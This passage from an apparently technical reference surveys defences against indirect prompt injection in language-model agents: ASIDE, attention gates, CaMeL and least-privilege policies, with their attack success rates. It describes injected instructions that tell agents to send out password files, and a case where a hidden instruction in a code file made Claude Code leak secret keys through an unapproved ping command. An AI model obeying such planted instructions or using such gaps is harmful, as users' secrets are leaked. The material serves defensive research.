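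These failures suggest that the model had learned to follow the first instruction it saw. Each training example contained a single turn, so this shortcut would have worked about as well as identifying the trusted source. Wang and colleagues found the same dependence on position in their models. Shilov and colleagues think more varied training data might prevent these failures.

### Adding a protected measurement

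If two channels produce nearly the same observations, the system needs a better signal. Tikhonov regularisation reduced the noise in the two-channel example by discarding most of the difference between the channels, whereas a new sensor can measure that difference.

Suppose the extra sensor reads

(s₁ − s₂)/√2

which is the part of the signal in the weak direction. The strong direction keeps its singular value of about 1.414. The new sensor adds 1 to the square of the weak direction's singular value, which was 0.0002, so the singular value becomes

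√(0.0002 + 1) ≈ 1

With the new sensor, the largest noise amplification falls from about 71 to about 1. Noise of length 0.01, which used to make the two channels tie, now moves the answer by at most 0.01, even if some of it affects the new sensor. If the attacker can disturb only the original 10,000 sensors, the same noise changes the recovered difference by 0.00014.

Adding a sensor works only if the attacker cannot overwrite its reading. The new sensor reads 0.71 when only the first channel is active and −0.71 when only the second is. An attacker who replaces the first value with the second makes the decoder return almost exactly (0, 1) instead of (1, 0), without touching any other sensor. The other readings would differ by only 0.02 from those expected for the decoder's answer, so a consistency check could catch the forgery only if ordinary noise were smaller than that. If the new sensor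 is unprotected, the attacker therefore needs to forge only one reading instead of coordinating changes to thousands.

A reserved role tag is a language model's protected measurement, but its effect on the hidden states may be too weak many tokens later. Researchers have tried to fix this by marking every token with its source, so that the network doesn't have to carry that information forward from the tag.

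### Segment embeddings and ASIDE

Segment embeddings mark each token's role by adding a vector to the token's embedding. The model learns one vector for each role during training, and software selects which one to add based on where the text came from. An attacker cannot change that selection by typing something.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. It divides the embedding into pairs of numbers and replaces each pair (a, b) with (−b, a). The inner product of the old and new pairs is −ab + ba = 0, so the two embeddings are perpendicular. The distance between a word's embedding in an instruction and its embedding in data is therefore 1.41 times the length of either, whereas an ordinary model uses the same embedding in both. The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters, but the model needs further training to learn what it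 means.

Zverev and colleagues compared both designs with ordinary models in which special tokens and a written explanation marked the data. They trained six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on the same ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. The table gives average attack success rates on four sets of indirect prompt injections. The figures for segment embeddings were calculated from the results for each model.

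| Test | Ordinary | Segment embeddings | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, familiar attacks | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, unfamiliar attacks | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |

Segment embeddings helped little and made the last result worse. ASIDE helped on average, but unevenly. On the familiar StruQ attacks, it reduced the success rate from 33.4% to 9.6% for Mistral 7B, but only from 44.3% to 43.7% for Llama 2 7B.

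Results from linear probes may explain the difference. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe could perfectly separate instructions from data right after the embedding step with either segment embeddings or ASIDE. In later layers, probe accuracy fell to about the ordinary model's level with segment embeddings but remained highest with ASIDE. A signal that is strong at the input can therefore fade before the layers that determine the response. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies* also reports that segment embeddings mainly changed how readily a model refused, not how accurately it resolved conflicts.

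Zverev and colleagues also showed that the rotation itself affects behaviour. In a trained ASIDE model, they gave the injected instruction ordinary embeddings instead of rotated ones, and the model followed it almost twice as often. This is stronger evidence than a probe score, because only the source signal changed.

These tests used fixed attacks and single-turn conversations, so they do not show how well ASIDE resists an adaptive attacker. Adding ASIDE to an existing assistant can also break other abilities. Shilov and colleagues tried several ways of adapting the method to train gpt-oss-20b. Even with the best one, the model lost most of its ability to call tools and completed only 10% of the tasks in AgentDojo.

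### Attention gates

In October 2026, Shilov and colleagues proposed another way to use the source. Attention in a transformer has many parallel parts, called heads, each of which sets the weight given to every earlier token. Their method adds to each head a gate that can reduce the weight of text from a particular source. It distinguishes three sources: trusted text, untrusted text and the tokens that mark roles.

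Before normalising its weights, a head gives token j a score zⱼ. The gate changes this score to

zⱼ + log σ(g)

where g is a learned number for that head and pair of sources, and σ(g) lies between 0 and 1. Since attention takes the exponential of each score, the gate multiplies the token's weight by σ(g). Suppose a head would give equal weight to a user's request and an injected instruction. If the gate is 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the split changes from 50–50 to about 91–9. Other heads can keep their gates open, so the model can still read the web page.

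Each head needs only nine of these numbers, or 46,080 for all of Llama 3.3 70B, while SecAlign changes 349 million. Shilov and colleagues trained both methods on the same examples, then attacked them with RL-Hammer, which trains a language model to write injections that work against a chosen target. The table gives the attack success rates, with the strongest attacker they found in each adaptive test.

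| Model and attack | No added defence | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, fixed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, adaptive | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, fixed | 16% | 5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, adaptive | 99% | 82% | 1% |

The gated models' low rates may partly reflect a poorly trained attacker. When the attacker trained against the gated gpt-oss-20b, only 3.2% of its attempts succeeded, so it had few successes to learn from. The attacker that reached 10% had trained against the SecAlign version.

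An attacker with access to the model's parameters did better. Shilov and colleagues had an AI model revise such an attack 50 times against the gates. The revised attack succeeded in half of the cases, but needed about three times as much computation to do so as it did against the original model or SecAlign. A likely reason is that σ(g) in the formula never reaches zero, so no gate closes completely. An attacker can cancel a gate of 0.1 by finding words that raise the head's score by about 2.3, or by using ten times as many words with the same score. Pant and colleagues exempt hard attention masks from their argument that perfect protection is impossible, but not softer ways of marking the source.

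The gates barely lowered scores on most ordinary tests. Given five worked examples, gpt-oss-20b scored 67.2% on a set of difficult exam questions, down from 68.3%. But on one test of agents, Llama's completion rate fell from 33.7% to 18.3%. The gates also made gpt-oss-20b worse at warning the user, and it flagged injected instructions in only 3.1% of emails, down from 11.0%. Some heads had learned to pay more attention to untrusted text, and when the researchers left only those gates on, the model flagged 28.2%. Reporting an attack therefore requires a different use of attention than ignoring it.

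Shilov and colleagues trained Ye and colleagues' role probes on the gated model. The probes recognised tool output more accurately than they did on the original model, and the injected text looked less like user text. This fits the idea that the original model had the source in its input but did not use it enough. The examiner should still check whether the improvement holds when user-style text appears in tool results.

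### CaMeL

The repairs so far leave the final decision to a network that an attacker can influence. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, moves part of that decision into ordinary software. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describe how CaMeL divides the work. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email meeting notes to the address that Bob gives in them.

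1. A planning model sees the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program that opens the notes, finds Bob's address and sends the email.
2. A second, quarantined model reads the notes and returns the address. It cannot call any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks a security policy before every tool call.

A program's control flow is the order of its steps. The sentence "also send the password file" in the notes may completely fool the quarantined model, but the model cannot add a step to the program. In the example that opened this reference, the program for summarising a web page would contain no upload, so the page could not cause one. This protection works even if the model cannot recognise who wrote the sentence. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that it also works when the developer has no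 access to the model's parameters.

The protection depends on the interpreter and the policy. CaMeL writes its programs in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that features inherited from Python make it hard to prove where information can flow. For example, an error caused by untrusted data can change which step runs next.

False data can mislead the assistant even when the program runs as planned. For example, the notes might give the attacker's address as Bob's. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes such data-flow attacks, which corrupt the contents of the right task, from control-flow attacks, which make the agent do a different task. A policy against sending private notes to addresses found in untrusted text can stop the email, but it would also block the email if the address were genuine, unless the user approved it. If a web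 page lists a false price, a summary will repeat it, because a record of where the price came from does not show whether it is true.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Researchers disagree about how much usefulness CaMeL gives up. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the loss "comparatively modest" and expects it to shrink as models become better at planning and writing code. Other tests found a large loss. In *CapLite* (2026), which tested agents built on small language models, only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but the agents completed only about 29% of their tasks while under attack. Three less strict defences completed 35% to 41% and let many more attacks through. The CapLite design, which is simpler, matched CaMeL's completion rate at 5.5 times lower cost, and no attack on it succeeded.

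In *The Devil is in the Context*, the defence CaMeL reduced attack success from 17.5% to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of tasks. Another defence, PromptArmor, allowed 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of tasks. With so few cases, the difference in attack success could be chance, but the difference in completed tasks is too large to be chance.

The policy checks seem to account for part of the drop in task completion. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that with the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but its completion rate collapsed. With the checks off, some attacks succeeded. In two trials, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that would carry out whichever tool call the file named, which gave the attacker control of the program.

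The loss in capability is hard to remove because a planner that never sees outside data cannot adapt its plan to that data. It can follow an installation guide only if the guide's text can influence what it does. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that CaMeL and three other systems failed on the same few cases, including one in which the agent has to follow payment instructions in a document. It attributes these failures to a limit of information-flow control, since the user did ask the agent to follow the document. Weak planning by small models probably adds to the loss, and that part should shrink with better models.

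### Limiting what a successful attack can do

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed. In its 2025 post, David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but David C argues that they may never fully fix it in a language model. Developers should therefore reduce both the chance of an attack and the damage it can do. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model.

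The post recommends safeguards that limit the system's actions without relying on a language model. One simple rule, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading text from some party should have only that party's privileges. A stranger who sends an email has no right to open the user's files, so an assistant reading that email shouldn't be able to open them either. In the opening example, the assistant would lose access to the credentials as soon as it opened the web page.

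David C still recommends marking data clearly because this makes attacks harder, but is more sceptical of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword the instruction. The post also advises logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the early failures may give a warning.

External rules can fail too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, which asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out. It didn't ask before running `ping`, which checks whether another computer is reachable. An instruction hidden in a code file told the assistant to read secret keys and ping an address containing them. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker's server. The policy's exception for `ping` mattered more here than the model's mistake in following the instruction.

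The same paper examined ten other real attacks and found uncontrolled information flow in all eleven. It recommends giving an agent only the permissions its task needs and checking every request before it takes effect. Fixed permissions are hard to write for an agent whose task changes with each conversation, and translating a user's request into a precise policy remains an open problem. A user may also approve a harmful action without understanding it.

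### Matching the repair to the fault

The attack success rate from the previous section, ma + (1 − m)b, helps in choosing between repairs inside and outside the model. Better source signals mainly reduce m, the probability that the model mistakes the source. They help little if most successful attacks happen when the model identifies the source correctly but obeys it anyway. Training on the hierarchy may reduce b, the probability that the model obeys a source it has correctly identified, as well. External limits reduce the harm without changing any of these probabilities.

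The table lists the most direct repair for each fault. The last column describes what the examiner would see if that repair failed.

| Fault | Repair | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Software loses the source or lets an attacker forge it | Record the source and block forged tags | Two different histories still produce the same tokens |
| Observations of two channels nearly coincide | Add a protected measurement | The observations stay close, or changing the new measurement alone flips the answer |
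| Observations are far apart but the decoder uses brittle patterns | Adversarial training or a Lipschitz limit | A stronger attack lowers accuracy, or too much ordinary accuracy is lost |
| The model has the source but relies on style or position | Hierarchy training with varied examples | The model treats an instruction the same way whoever gives it, or fails when the prompt's format changes |
| The source signal fades in later layers or long passages | ASIDE or attention gates | Probes lose the source in later layers, or longer injections work better |
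| The model knows the source and obeys anyway | External policy and fewer privileges | A permitted tool call does harm, or ordinary tasks stop working |

A developer may need several of these repairs at once. Shilov and colleagues present their gates as part of a larger defence, because the gates enforce a boundary between trusted and untrusted text but do not determine where that boundary should be. After each repair, the examiner should repeat the adaptive attacks and the harmless tasks, including those in which the user wants the assistant to follow instructions from a document.
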